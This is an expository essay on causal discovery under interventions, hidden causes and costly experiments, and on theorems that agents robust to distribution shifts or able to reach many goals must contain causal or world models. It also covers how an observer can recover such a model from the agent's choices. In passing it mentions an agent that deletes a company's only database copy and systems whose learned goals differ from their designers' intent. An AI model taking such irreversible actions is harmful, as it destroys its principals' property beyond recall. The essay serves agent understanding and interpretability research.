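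Setting each variable in turn solves part of the problem. *Computationally and statistically efficient learning of causal Bayes nets using path queries* (2017) points out that it reveals pairs of variables connected only by a hidden factor, such as the coin toss in the two-variable record. Eberhardt and colleagues conjectured that N single-variable experiments always suffice to find the causal relations among N observed variables. There is good reason to think this is true in linear models, because the experiments give the total effect of each variable on every other, and the direct effects can be calculated from these. *Causal Network Discovery from Interventional Count Data with Latent Linear DAGs* (2026) proves a result of this type for a linear system that researchers observe only through noisy counts.

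Without linearity, experiments that set one variable at a time can leave the causal structure ambiguous. Suppose X affects Y, Y affects Z, and each pair of variables also has a hidden common cause. An experimenter who wants to know whether X also affects Z by another route could set X, but any change in Z could have come through Y. Setting Y instead blocks that route, but X and Z remain correlated because of their hidden common cause. No independence test on data from these experiments will answer the question, but randomising X while also setting Y can.

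Finding hidden causes requires comparing what follows when X happens to have a value with what follows when someone sets X to that value. *Partial Structure Discovery is Sufficient for No-regret Learning in Causal Bandits* (2024) finds that its tests for hidden causes require more samples than learning which variables affect which.

Feedback adds further difficulty. Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Design of Experiment for Discovering Directed Mixed Graph*, give the example of warming that thaws permafrost, which releases gases that cause more warming, while other environmental factors may influence both. They prove that feedback and hidden causes together can require more experiments, and experiments on more variables at once, than feedback alone. Their method recovers all the arrows, and all the hidden common causes except those shared by two variables that directly affect each other.

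### Actions that are impossible, costly or dangerous

If nobody can set Y in the three-variable example, an experimenter can set X and then, if necessary, Z, so the restriction adds at most one experiment. If she can set only X, she may never learn whether the true graph is X ← Y → Z or X ← Y ← Z. Setting several variables at once, which gives the logarithmic bounds, is often impossible too. *Budgeted Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning* (2017) makes this point about biology and instead studies how much of a graph a fixed number of single-variable interventions can reveal.

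When variables differ only in how much it costs to intervene on them, planning the experiments helps. *Efficient Intervention Design for Causal Discovery with Latents* (Addanki, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2020) gives a method for finding which variables affect which, directly or indirectly, at no more than twice the lowest possible cost, even with hidden common causes.

Dangerous experiments are harder to plan around, because the bounds assume an experimenter can repeat every intervention under the same conditions. An agent that deletes a company's only copy of a database cannot restore it and try again. Even repeatable experiments can do harm. In the earlier drug example, giving the drug to a hundred randomly chosen patients would leave about fifteen fewer survivors than giving it to none of them. An agent can experiment on a simulation or a copy instead, but the results carry over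 only if it has the same mechanisms as the original.

One response is to aim to learn less than the whole causal graph. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) starts with a set of candidate models and a list of permitted interventions. Each intervention has a penalty that rises with its departure from the present state. The procedure repeatedly runs an intervention for which the candidates predict different results and discards those that predicted the wrong one. It stops when the remaining candidates predict the same result for every permitted intervention up to a chosen penalty. If each result is a yes or a no, and the permitted interventions can separate the candidates into C groups, any method needs at least log₂ C interventions in the worst case.

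The researchers tested this on image classifiers that might have been responding to either the shape of a digit or the colour of its ink. Their procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to establish what a network was responding to. However, the guarantee depends on the true model being among the candidates. When a network bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on, twenty random checks refuted 69% of the guarantees that covered interventions on that unit. Even a valid guarantee doesn't cover forbidden actions, because models that give the same predictions for everything that is safe to try can still give different predictions for a disaster.

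### Not knowing what the variables are

All the bounds assume that the list of variables is given. A robot with a camera receives pixels, and it has to work out which objects and properties to treat as variables before it can find the causal relations between them. It also may not know which variables its actions set. *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions* (2023) calls the case where the variables are hidden and the targets of the interventions are unknown "a very different setting" from the usual one.

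*Intervene, Calibrate, Discover* (2026) reports an attempt to learn causal graphs from images. In a controlled task, the system recovered the true graph when it received 1,800 or 3,600 additional records from interventions. The same number of additional observations left six arrows without a direction. This agrees with the theory, but choosing the interventions cleverly saved no records compared with intervening on the variables in turn. The system made many mistakes on harder tasks, and on two of them it scored 0.24 and 0.28 out of 1 for finding the right arrows.

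## Must an agent that copes with changed conditions have learned a causal model?

Many AI systems adapt to a wide range of tasks although nobody gave them a causal graph. They may have learned about causes anyway, or they may manage without that knowledge. One way to find out is to work out what an agent must know to perform as well as it does.

A thermostat can keep a room warm without any model of how heating works. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, points out that if someone connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will chill the room, because it runs whatever device it is connected to when the temperature drops. An agent that kept the room warm after every such rewiring would need to know what each part does.

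In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that any agent that does well under a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment, at least approximately. Distribution shifts are changes in how an environment produces its data between training and use. Richens and Everitt also point out that the good regulator theorem of 1970 proves only that some optimal controller is a function of the system's state, and that this function could be trivial. People often credit that theorem with the much stronger claim that a good controller must have a model of what it controls.

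Pearl and Bareinboim had studied which causal knowledge a learner needs to apply conclusions from one environment in another. But their theory covers learners that make assumptions only about causal structure. Neural networks rely on many other assumptions, which might have been enough for good performance. Richens and Everitt therefore assume nothing about the agent's design or training.

### The decision task

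The environment consists of variables that each have finitely many values, including every common cause of two or more of them. Its causal model is the causal graph together with the probabilities of each variable given its direct causes. This is enough to predict the result of any intervention. A structural causal model contains more and would also answer counterfactual questions.

The agent observes some of the variables, or none, and makes one decision. A known utility function gives it a score that depends on the decision and on some of the variables. Its regret is its shortfall in expected score.

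The shifts in the theorem are local interventions. Each applies a fixed function to a variable's value regardless of the other variables, such as setting it to a constant, adding 3 to it, or swapping 0 and 1. Richens and Everitt leave out changes such as making Y depend on X. That change would create a loop if Y already affects X, so defining it requires knowing the graph. They include mixtures, which apply one local intervention with some probability and another the rest of the time. They also include hiding some observations from the agent.

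The result depends on two main assumptions. The first is that the task is unmediated, meaning that the decision does not affect any variable that in turn affects the score. Diagnosing a disease from a scan meets this assumption because the diagnosis does not change the disease, but steering a car violates it. The second, domain dependence, is that the best policy depends on the probabilities in the environment. If one decision were best in all circumstances, an agent could always make it without learning anything about the environment.

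Theorem 1 covers agents that have an optimal policy for every mixture of local interventions. Those policies determine the causal graph and the joint probabilities of all the variables that directly or indirectly affect the score. This holds for all environments except a set of measure zero, as in the causal hierarchy theorem. The exceptions need finely tuned numbers. For instance, a variable might change how widely another one varies without changing the average score of any decision, so it would not affect the agent's choices.

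### Reading probabilities from decisions

Suppose an agent must guess whether Y is 0 or 1, and it scores 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. It observes nothing before it guesses, but it knows how the conditions have changed. With probability q, someone sets X to 1 and leaves Y alone. Otherwise, they set Y to 0.

Let p stand for P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)). Y is 1 with probability qp, so the expected payoffs are

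guessing 1: qp

guessing 0: 1 − qp

They are equal when q = 1/(2p). A perfect agent guesses 0 when q is below this value and 1 when q is above it. If an observer finds that the agent switches at q = 0.625, then p must be 1/(2 × 0.625), or 0.8. The observer has learned the effect of an intervention by watching the agent's guesses, without seeing X or Y.

This is the figure that distinguished the three mechanisms behind the two-variable record. When X causes Y, p is 0.8. Under the other two mechanisms p is 0.5, and the agent has no reason to guess 1 unless q reaches 1. So we can tell from the agent's behaviour whether X causes Y, even though the record is consistent with all three mechanisms.

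To confirm that X affects Y, the observer needs the same probability with X set to 0. That probability is 0.2, so an agent facing the same kind of mixture would guess 0 whatever the value of q. The observer therefore mixes setting X to 0 with setting Y to 1. The agent now switches from 1 to 0 when q × 0.8 reaches one half, again at q = 0.625. Y is 1 with probability 0.8 when X is set to 1 and 0.2 when X is set to 0, so X affects Y.

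The observer can then work backwards to earlier causes. Suppose W affects X and X affects Y, and someone sets W to 1 with probability q and otherwise sets Y to 0. If the agent switches at about 0.676, then Y is 1 with probability 0.74 after W is set to 1. Let r be the probability that X is 1 in that case. The observer already knows how Y depends on X, so

0.8r + 0.2(1 − r) = 0.74

and r is 0.9. The general proof repeats this for every path of causes that leads to the score. At each step it holds the variables off the path constant and merges the values of the newest variable into two groups, so that each equation has one unknown.

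The agent only guesses Y, yet we can work out from its guesses how W affects X. Richens and Everitt find this surprising because the best decisions seem to depend only on the average score. In terms of Pearl's hierarchy, they say, the optimal policies under all these shifts are a small part of the interventional level but determine the rest of it.

The theorem does not apply to variables that make no difference to the agent. Suppose Y causes X, and the agent has to guess Y. If the agent doesn't see X and its reward doesn't depend on X, it can make the best possible guess about Y without knowing that X exists. If it sees X before guessing, X is a clue about Y, and the agent has to know how reliable that clue is under each shift.

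### Agents that make mistakes

No real agent is optimal, so Theorem 2 allows a regret of up to δ under every shift. The observer can then recover an approximate model in which every probability is within γ(δ) of the true one, where γ(0) = 0 and γ grows linearly with δ when δ is small.

In the guessing task, an agent with δ = 0.05 may guess wrongly whenever the two payoffs differ by no more than 0.05, so it can switch anywhere between about 0.594 and 0.656. An observer who assumes the agent switches at the optimal point will estimate p to be between 0.76 and 0.84. If δ is 0.1, the estimate can fall between 0.73 and 0.89, so doubling the regret roughly doubles the error.

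These errors can hide weak causes. If setting X to 1 raises the probability of Y only from 0.50 to 0.53, an observer cannot distinguish the effect from the agent's imprecision. Richens and Everitt's procedure adds an arrow only when imprecision could not explain the difference, so the recovered graph contains no false arrows but may lack some real ones. If the agent is allowed enough regret, no causal structure can be recovered. For example, an agent with an allowance of 0.6 could guess 0 every time, because its largest loss, which occurs when p is 0.8, would be 0.6.

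A LessWrong post, *Proof Explained for Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, argues that Theorem 2 needs three further conditions that the paper does not state. The agent must not randomise, its regret must be small in every situation it might observe, not just on average, and its decisions must switch cleanly at a single point. Switching back and forth matters little in the guessing task, because an agent that does not randomise can guess wrongly only between 0.594 and 0.656. One that randomises can also guess wrongly outside that range, but only occasionally, and at most one time in twelve when q is 1. An observer who goes by its more frequent guess would still put p between 0.73 and 0.89. The condition on regret matters more, because an agent could behave absurdly in a situation that arises once in a thousand cases and still have low average regret. An observer could learn little about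 the environment from its behaviour in that situation.

Richens and Everitt tested how quickly the recovered model got worse as the permitted regret increased. They generated 1,000 random environments, each with a decision between two options and two hidden binary variables joined by an arrow in one direction or the other. The simulated agent chose at random whenever the worse option was within the permitted regret. Even when that regret was 30% of the difference in expected score between the two options before the shift, the procedure found the right direction in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing.

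This result is encouraging about tolerance for error, but the environments were tiny, and the observer knew the variables and the utility function. Richens and Everitt also calculated the simulated agent's decisions from the true model, so the test shows how much an observer can recover from a robust agent but provides no evidence about how an agent becomes robust.

Theorem 3 is the converse. Anyone with the causal model can calculate an optimal policy for every shift, and if the model has small errors, regret grows linearly with them. This works for any utility function that depends on the variables in the model. In the chain from W to Y, for example, the switch points of an agent that earns money by guessing Y contain enough information to choose the best guesses about X. Richens and Everitt suggest this might help explain how training on a narrow objective can produce general competence.

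### Agents whose actions change the environment

The unmediated assumption excludes nearly all systems that change things, which are the systems meant in the argument that acting lets AI escape the causal critique. A robot that moves a box, or a language model agent that edits a file, affects its score through the state of the world. Richens and Everitt expected their results to extend to such cases, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs.

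Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove that agents that cope with changed conditions must have learned a causal model even when their actions affect their environment. Their example is a robot in an industrial plant that uses tools, moves around and transforms products. Their algorithm recovers causal knowledge from such an agent's optimal policies and can start from whatever part of the causal structure the observer already knows. They also apply the result to tasks in which the agent makes a series of decisions and sees only part of the state of the world.

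Some of their results concern several agents in one environment. Ceriscioli and Mohan identify conditions under which a single robust agent is enough to recover the full causal model, from which an observer can then work out optimal policies for the others. This removes the most obvious reason for thinking that the theorem might not apply to agents at all. (A companion theorem concerns agents that reach many different goals, whose choices reveal the transition probabilities of their environment.)

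### Knowing which shift has occurred

Richens and Everitt give the agent a description of the shift, just as the agent in the guessing task knew the value of q. They use the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. She knows about the treatment but cannot experiment on the patients to see what has changed. To make good decisions from the first day, she has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms.

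An agent usually isn't told about a shift. If a web service changes its behaviour without notice, the agent finds out only from what it observes. The theorem therefore seems to describe an artificial kind of agent that has direct access to the truth about its environment.

Richens and Everitt answer that coping with an unknown shift is strictly harder than coping with one that has been described to the agent. An agent that does well without a description of the shift would still do well if it were given the description and ignored it, so the theorem applies to that agent too. The same reasoning covers an agent that infers the shift from its observations and then acts on the inference.

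This reply is valid, but it leaves open whether such agents exist. Suppose the agent in the guessing task does not know q. Always guessing 0 loses 0.6 when q is 1, and always guessing 1 loses 1 when q is 0. Even by randomising, the agent cannot keep its regret below 0.375 in both cases. An agent that receives no clues therefore cannot meet a tight bound here, however much it knows about X and Y, so the theorem has no consequences for it.

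An agent that does receive clues can use them to work out what has changed. In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026), the agent represents possible shifts as interventions on a causal model and updates its beliefs about the current state and the current shift together. But the agent is given the causal model at the start, so the paper shows how causal knowledge could help with unknown shifts rather than how an agent would get it.

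### Coping with every shift

The theorem also requires the agent to be robust to local interventions on every variable in the environment, including those it cannot see. Mixtures of these interventions can produce any joint distribution of the variables, so the doctor would have to make good decisions in wards with any combination of diseases. Human doctors presumably would not manage this.

Richens and Everitt acknowledge that this is a large set of shifts. They expect that robustness to fewer shifts would still require some causal knowledge, though less than the full model. This is plausible, and the guessing task supports it, since a single switch point is enough to reveal one probability. But they have not proved it, and it leaves open which parts of the model an agent must have if it copes with, say, ten altered versions of a test. The theorem also does not cover some changes, such as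 new variables or a change in which cases get into the data.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study the opposite extreme, in which an observer sees the agent in only one environment. They assume the agent is grounded there, meaning it has correct beliefs about the effects of its own decisions. They then ask what the observer can predict about the agent's decisions after an intervention on some other variable.

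In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B, and blood pressure also affects the outcome. Blood pressure has the value 1 in 40% of patients. For them, B always works and A works half the time. For the rest, each treatment works a third of the time. Doctors now want to use the system for people who take another drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1.

The observed data cannot show which treatment the AI will consider better. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that agree on everything that has happened so far, and a grounded AI could have either one. In the first, fixing blood pressure makes treatment A work for 20% of patients and treatment B for 80%. In the second, A works for 80% and B for 40%.

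The range follows from the same reasoning that gave an interval of 0.4 to 0.9 for the two-variable record. The 40% of patients who already have the right blood pressure contribute 0.4 to B's success rate and 0.2 to A's, a difference of 0.2 in B's favour. Nobody has seen what would happen to the other 60% with their blood pressure at 1, so they could change the difference by up to 0.6 in either direction. B's advantage therefore lies between −0.4 and 0.8. The behavioural evidence narrows the original range of −1 to 1, but either choice could still be better.

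If 80% of patients had a blood pressure of 1 and the success rates among them were the same as before, B's advantage would lie between 0.2 and 0.6, and an observer could be sure the AI would not prefer A. Bellot and colleagues prove a general condition for when an observer can exclude a decision. Roughly, excluding one becomes easier the more often the new circumstances occurred in training. They also prove that an observer cannot infer from behaviour alone whether an AI regards its own decisions as fair or harmful.

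Their results fit Theorem 1. Competence in one environment is compatible with many causal models, and narrowing them to one requires competence under many shifts.

### Recovering the model in practice

If robust agents contain this much information, people might want to extract it. Richens and Everitt mention systems that control plasma in fusion experiments or predict how proteins fold, which may perform well without adding to anyone's understanding. A causal model extracted from a robust controller could supply some of that understanding.

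But the observer has to know what the agent wants. Suppose the agent in the guessing task earns 2 for correctly guessing 1 and still earns 1 for correctly guessing 0. It now switches at q = 1/(3p). If it switches at 0.625, p is about 0.53, but an observer who believed the rewards were equal would calculate 0.8. As Levine notes, the same behaviour fits many combinations of a goal and a model, so no one can recover both from behaviour without further assumptions. This problem is likely to matter for systems whose goals came from training and may differ from what their designers intended.

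The theorems also assume that the observer has unlimited access to the agent's exact policy. The observer needs little of that access when the agent is perfect and there is only one probability to find. Ten questions, each halving the range in which the switch must lie, locate it to within 0.001. An observer who instead tries random values of q and counts how often the agent guesses 0 needs about a thousand trials to estimate p with a standard error of 0.02.

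Recovering the causal graph from an agent's behavior is harder when the agent is imperfect and the observer sees only individual actions, because errors about one variable lead to errors about its causes. Levine says it is an open problem how many experiments are needed to recover the graph and all its probabilities to a given accuracy, and how that number depends on the agent's regret. He suggests starting with environments with only two variables, so even the simplest cases seem to be unsolved.

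### Is the model inside the agent?

The guessing agent could work by storing the rule "guess 1 when q is above 0.625". An observer can calculate 0.8 from that rule, but the agent need not store or use 0.8 itself. Levine makes the same point about the theorem in general, saying that it leaves open whether and how the agent represents the model.

This objection is stronger because the causal graph recovered depends on which variables the observer chooses. Someone could question a heating engineer about valves and water pressure, or about rooms and comfort, and recover a different graph each time. Both graphs would describe her decisions correctly, but it would be odd to conclude that she had exactly these two diagrams in her head.

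Richens and Everitt claim only that the agent's policy is informationally equivalent to a causal model, meaning that anyone could use the policy to answer any question they could answer with the model. In their later work with Bellot, they say they are modelling an AI's decisions and make no claim about its cognitive architecture. So they largely accept the objection, and the phrase "world model" in the first paper's title suggests more than they prove.

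This weaker claim is still relevant to the causal critique, which is about whether a learner has enough information to answer causal questions. But a system might contain that information and be able to use it only for the decisions it was trained on. The guessing agent would need a way to turn its switch points into an answer about X, and the theorem does not provide one.

The number of possible interventions is also a practical reason to doubt that a robust agent could work from a list of rules. If an intervention can leave each of 20 binary variables alone, set it to 0, set it to 1 or flip it, there are about a trillion local interventions, not counting mixtures. A causal model of the same variables needs at most 80 probabilities if no variable has more than two direct causes. An agent with limited memory would have to compress the list, and something like a causal model is an efficient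 way to do so. This makes an internal model more likely, though other compact methods might exist.

Direct evidence has to come from looking inside particular systems. Richens and Everitt cite a language model other researchers trained to predict legal moves in Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and when researchers altered that representation, its predictions changed to match, even for positions unlike any in its training data.

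### Knowing causes and learning them

The theorem gives some support to both sides of the argument about machine learning. Pearl concluded that human-level AI would need causal models, and the theorem supports his conclusion if human-level AI has to be robust to a wide range of shifts. But the theorem also applies to systems whose designers never thought about causes, so a neural network may have causal knowledge that nobody built in, and its robustness would be the evidence for it.

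But the theorem describes what a robust agent must know without explaining how the agent could learn it. Richens and Everitt write that training for reward across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, but that a simple reward signal may not be enough. If the training data do not identify the model, the agent cannot learn it and therefore cannot be robust.

They illustrate this with a program that learns to predict a label Y from features X, where the label causes the features. To cope with shifts in both variables, the program must know which one causes the other. Without further assumptions, labelled examples can't settle this, just as the two-variable record couldn't. Unlabelled examples from an environment where someone has changed Y would help, because the features would then change too. The theorem therefore implies that limits on causal discovery also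 limit robustness, which extends the causal critique rather than answering it.

Acting does not automatically supply the missing data. The medical AI had tried both treatments and had established their effects exactly, so its data were interventional, but they did not determine which treatment would be better once a second drug had fixed everyone's blood pressure. This is because an agent's trials identify the effects of the variables it sets, and the AI had never set blood pressure.

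An agent can also keep a false causal model because it never tries the action that would expose the error. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent that is unsure which causal model is true and always takes the action that seems best. The agent can reach a steady state in which the results of that action agree with a false model, so it has no reason to revise its beliefs or try anything else. For example, an agent might believe that a server will crash unless it is restarted every night. If the agent restarts it every night and the server never crashes, the results agree with the belief, and the agent has no reason to skip a restart.

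## Must an agent that reaches many goals have learned how its world works?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals in one environment must have learned how that environment responds to its actions. It also proves that an observer can work out those responses from the agent's choices. By contrast, an agent whose only job is to keep a server running can restart it every night without knowing how often it would otherwise crash. That habit is not enough if the owner may also ask for a week without restarts, or for the longest possible run.

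The theorem bears on an old dispute about whether intelligent behaviour needs a model of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a machine can react to what it senses without any internal description. Model-free reinforcement learning, which trains a policy without training the system to predict the results of its actions, has since produced agents that handle many tasks. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, although the theorem does allow for model-free training. It implies that any general enough agent trained this way will have acquired a model.

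### Goals and failure rates

The environment in the theorem is a controlled Markov process. It has a finite number of states, and in each state the agent chooses an action. The probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the action, and the transition model gives these probabilities. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent sees the whole state, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other, so that no mistake is irreversible.

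In the simplest goals, the agent must reach a certain state, or take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these sub-goals, and the number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, n. A goal can also include alternatives. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The better choice depends on how likely each step of the repair is to work.

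The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible one:

P(agent reaches the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × (highest achievable probability)

If the best possible agent would reach a goal 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.5 must reach it at least 30% of the time. The theorem requires this for every goal up to depth n.

### Bets about a jammed door

Suppose a robot can push a jammed door, and each push opens it with probability 0.3. An observer wants to find this probability but can only give the robot goals and watch what it does. The observer tells the robot to turn left or right and then push the door ten times, closing it again whenever it opens. If the robot turns left, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times. If it turns right, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. The robot cannot influence how often the door opens, so its first turn is a bet on which of these will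 happen.

When k is 2, the door will open more than twice with probability 0.62, so a perfect agent turns right. When k is 3, the door will open at most three times with probability 0.65, so the agent turns left. The observer sees the agent switch at 3 out of 10 and estimates the door's probability of opening as 0.3.

Any probability between about 0.26 and 0.36 would put the switch in the same place. With 100 pushes, a switch at 30 would narrow the range to between 0.296 and 0.306, which is why we can estimate the probability more precisely from an agent that is competent at longer goals. Each push takes two sub-goals, one for pushing the closed door and one for the result. The first turn adds one more, so a goal with ten pushes has depth 21.

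An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong value of k. With δ = 0.5, the robot might already turn left when k is 2, or still turn right when k is 3, because in both cases the worse bet is more than half as likely to win as the better one. The observer's estimate could then be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4.

Repeating this for every state, action and result gives the whole transition model. The proof uses only the agent's competence at these bets, which are a small fraction of all goals of that depth. But an accurate transition model is enough to plan for any goal, so an agent that has mastered a limited set of simple tasks has, in principle, enough information to plan for all the others.

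The robot must bet with its first action, before it has pushed the door. An agent that starts out knowing nothing, experiments for a while and then performs well would lose many of these bets, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem describes what a competent agent knows once it has finished learning, whether it learned by acting or in some other way.

### How accurate the model must be

Richens and colleagues prove that the recovered probability P̂ differs from the true probability P by no more than the following amount:

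|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and n = 51, which allows 25 attempts, the largest possible error is 0.10 for a perfect agent and 0.14 for an agent with δ = 0.5. An agent with δ = 0.9 can succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but if this holds for goals up to depth 501, its largest possible error is also 0.10. Modest success at very long goals therefore limits the model's error as tightly as perfect success at shorter ones.

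The bound is conservative, since it allows an error of about 0.2 for the imperfect robot at the door, whose bets could mislead the observer by at most 0.1.

The error bound is loose for rare events. If P is 0.01 and n is 51, the bound for a perfect agent is 0.02, twice the probability. With 25 attempts, a perfect agent makes the same bets for every probability from 0 to about 0.027, so its choices don't show whether it regards an event as rare or impossible. An agent can therefore be very good at goals of limited length without knowing about unlikely accidents.

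### Why immediate goals and single goals reveal less

An agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need such a model. If one lever opens a gate with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.8, an agent that must open the gate with a single pull only needs to know that the first lever is more likely to work. It would choose the same lever if the probabilities were 0.02 and 0.01.

Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of a perfect agent of this kind cannot narrow the range for any transition probability. The same choices would be optimal in an environment where every action had the same effects, and those effects could have any probability. The guessing agent that revealed a probability of 0.8 also made only one decision at a time, but there the observer could vary the known probability q and compare the unknown probability with it. When the environment stays fixed, the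 goals have to provide the comparison, and goals that count successes over many attempts do so.

This also helps explain why the good regulator theorem is weak. According to Richens and colleagues, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved, under several strong assumptions, that an agent which makes its environment as predictable as possible follows a deterministic policy. Richens and colleagues say the pair treated this policy as a model because it assigns an action to each state. By that standard, if the best way to keep a tank from overflowing is always to leave the drain open, a drain stuck open would count as a model of the tank.

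Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, points out that an agent that always gives the same answer can do very well when that answer is almost always right. Good performance is therefore evidence that an agent has a model of its world only if the tasks include situations that require different answers.

An optimal policy for a single task contains limited information about the environment, even if the task is demanding. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that the amount, in bits, is the number of states multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, the amount needed to record one action for each state. A transition model for an environment of that size can have 1,900 independent probabilities, so 46 bits cannot specify it with any precision.

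### An experiment with agents that sometimes fail completely

Richens and colleagues tested their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. They trained agents on records of 500 to 10,000 random actions, with ten agents for each length. Because the actions were chosen at random, these records are interventional. Instead of the bet in the proof, the observer used a simpler one, between a run of successes and a run of failures.

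The table gives the average error of the recovered probabilities for some of the combinations they tried.

| Maximum goal depth | 500 actions in training | 2,000 actions | 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals halved the error for the agents with the most training but hardly reduced it for those with the least, presumably because those agents had not learned the environment accurately.

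At every length of training and every goal depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate models from agents that did well on average.

The kind of bet may explain this, because long runs magnify small mistakes. Suppose a door opens with probability 0.5, but the agent believes the probability is 0.45. If the agent must bet on either 100 openings in a row or 110 failures to open in a row, it chooses the failures, which are about a thousand times less likely than the openings. Its failure rate on this goal is 99.9%, although its belief is wrong by only 0.05.

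However, each agent in this experiment planned with an explicit model of the transition probabilities, which it estimated from its training record. The procedure had access only to the agents' choices. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent that has one, even when the agent performs unevenly. It doesn't test whether model-free training would produce such a model.

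The procedure can also recover false beliefs. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent plans well according to its own model, the same bets reveal that model to within the same error, whether or not the model is true. A result that is wrong about the world may therefore accurately describe what the agent believes. If the agent plans badly, the procedure can miss knowledge that the agent has.

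### Agents that randomise or do well only on average

The original theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random and that it meets the standard on every goal. Many trained agents sometimes choose at random and miss the standard on some goals. Two papers from 2026 relax these assumptions.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomise, provided δ is below 0.5. At 0.5, an agent could meet the standard by tossing a fair coin for every bet, and the observer would learn nothing from its choices. Below 0.5, the observer looks for the point where the agent's more frequent choice changes.

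The recovered model is less accurate when the agent randomises. For a transition with probability 0.5, 25 attempts and δ = 0.4, the bound on its error rises from 0.13 to 0.28. Cifuentes considers this natural, since an agent that mixes two strategies can avoid learning precisely which is better. The actual error is often smaller than the bound. In a worked example with a true probability of 0.35, 20 attempts and δ = 0.2, the estimate can only be 0.25, 0.30 or 0.35.

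Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals. A bet about 25 pushes of a door, written out in full, lists every possible sequence of successes and failures, which is more than 33 million. A bet between a run of successes and a run of failures, like those in the experiment, involves only two sequences.

At the jammed door, for example, a perfect agent would rather bet on three failures in a row (probability 0.34) than on one opening (0.3), but would rather bet on one opening than on four failures in a row (0.24). These two choices imply that the door opens with a probability between about 0.276 and 0.318. In general, the error in estimates from such bets shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n for agents that don't randomise and have δ below 0.5.

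Nayebi replaces the standard for every goal with a limit on average regret. Regret is measured as a share of the best possible success rate. This limit is closer to how developers evaluate agents, and it gives some theoretical support to the experiment, in which the agents did well only on average. The result also covers agents that randomise.

Nayebi's guarantee is weaker in that its error bound doesn't go to zero as goals get longer, whereas the original theorem's does as long as δ stays below 1. Nayebi's bound on the average error always includes a term larger than the average regret, so with an average regret of 5% it stays above 0.05 however long the goals are. This is reasonable, because an agent with low average regret can still be badly wrong about a few transitions.

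The average also covers a particular set of bets, with equal weight on every transition and every value of k. A high average score on ordinary tasks measures something different. As Nayebi notes, no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions that its goals never test.

### Agents that see only part of the world

Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent must know when it cannot see the whole state. Cifuentes proves that the result for agents that randomise still holds even if every state looks the same to the agent.

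This is less remarkable than it sounds. Suppose the robot at the jammed door is blind. If it moves at random, it will eventually push the closed door ten times, though it won't know when it has. Only the first turn requires knowledge, and it depends on the probability of 0.3 as before.

Cifuentes acknowledges that an agent in this setting can achieve a goal without realising it. The result depends on stating goals in terms of the true states. If goals referred only to what the agent observes, a blind agent could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities. The result also depends on the agent having unlimited time, since wandering at random would be a poor strategy if delays were penalised.

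Nayebi instead asks what an agent must be able to predict about its own observations. The agent bets on whether a sequence of actions will lead to a particular observation. If it only bets for or against, we can infer from its choices only which outcome is more likely. In Nayebi's proof, a perfect agent makes the same bets whether a hidden state has a probability of, say, 0.6 or 0.9.

Lotteries solve this problem. The agent chooses between betting on the observation and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. A perfect agent switches to the lottery when its chance exceeds the probability of the observation, much as the guessing agent switched at a certain value of q. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of δ̄, the expected squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most

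2δ̄ + 1/(4K²)

For ten lotteries and a perfect agent, this is 0.0025, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.05. If the average regret is 0.01, the typical error can be 0.15.

Good predictions may also require memory. Suppose two corridors look identical, but the exit is behind the left-hand door with probability 0.75 in one and 0.25 in the other. An agent could tell them apart by remembering how it got there. An agent that forgets its route must bet the same way in both, so its average regret over the two is at least one third. Nayebi proves more generally that an agent with low enough regret cannot treat two histories alike if they often call for opposite, confident bets.

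These results concern predictions of observations. Different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations whatever the agent does, and then none of its bets will distinguish them.

### New goals and new environments

A transition model gives the probability of each next state after each action. Nayebi states explicitly that the recovered probabilities are the effects of actions only if choosing an action counts as an intervention, so that P(next state | state, action) equals P(next state | state, do(action)). If the two differ by at most ε, the bound on the average error grows by ε. In the greedy casino, where players win half as often on a machine they choose as on one assigned to them, ε would be at least 0.15.

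An agent satisfies the assumption if it sees the whole state and bases its choices only on that state. The causal conclusion still depends on a causal premise, in keeping with Cartwright's adage.

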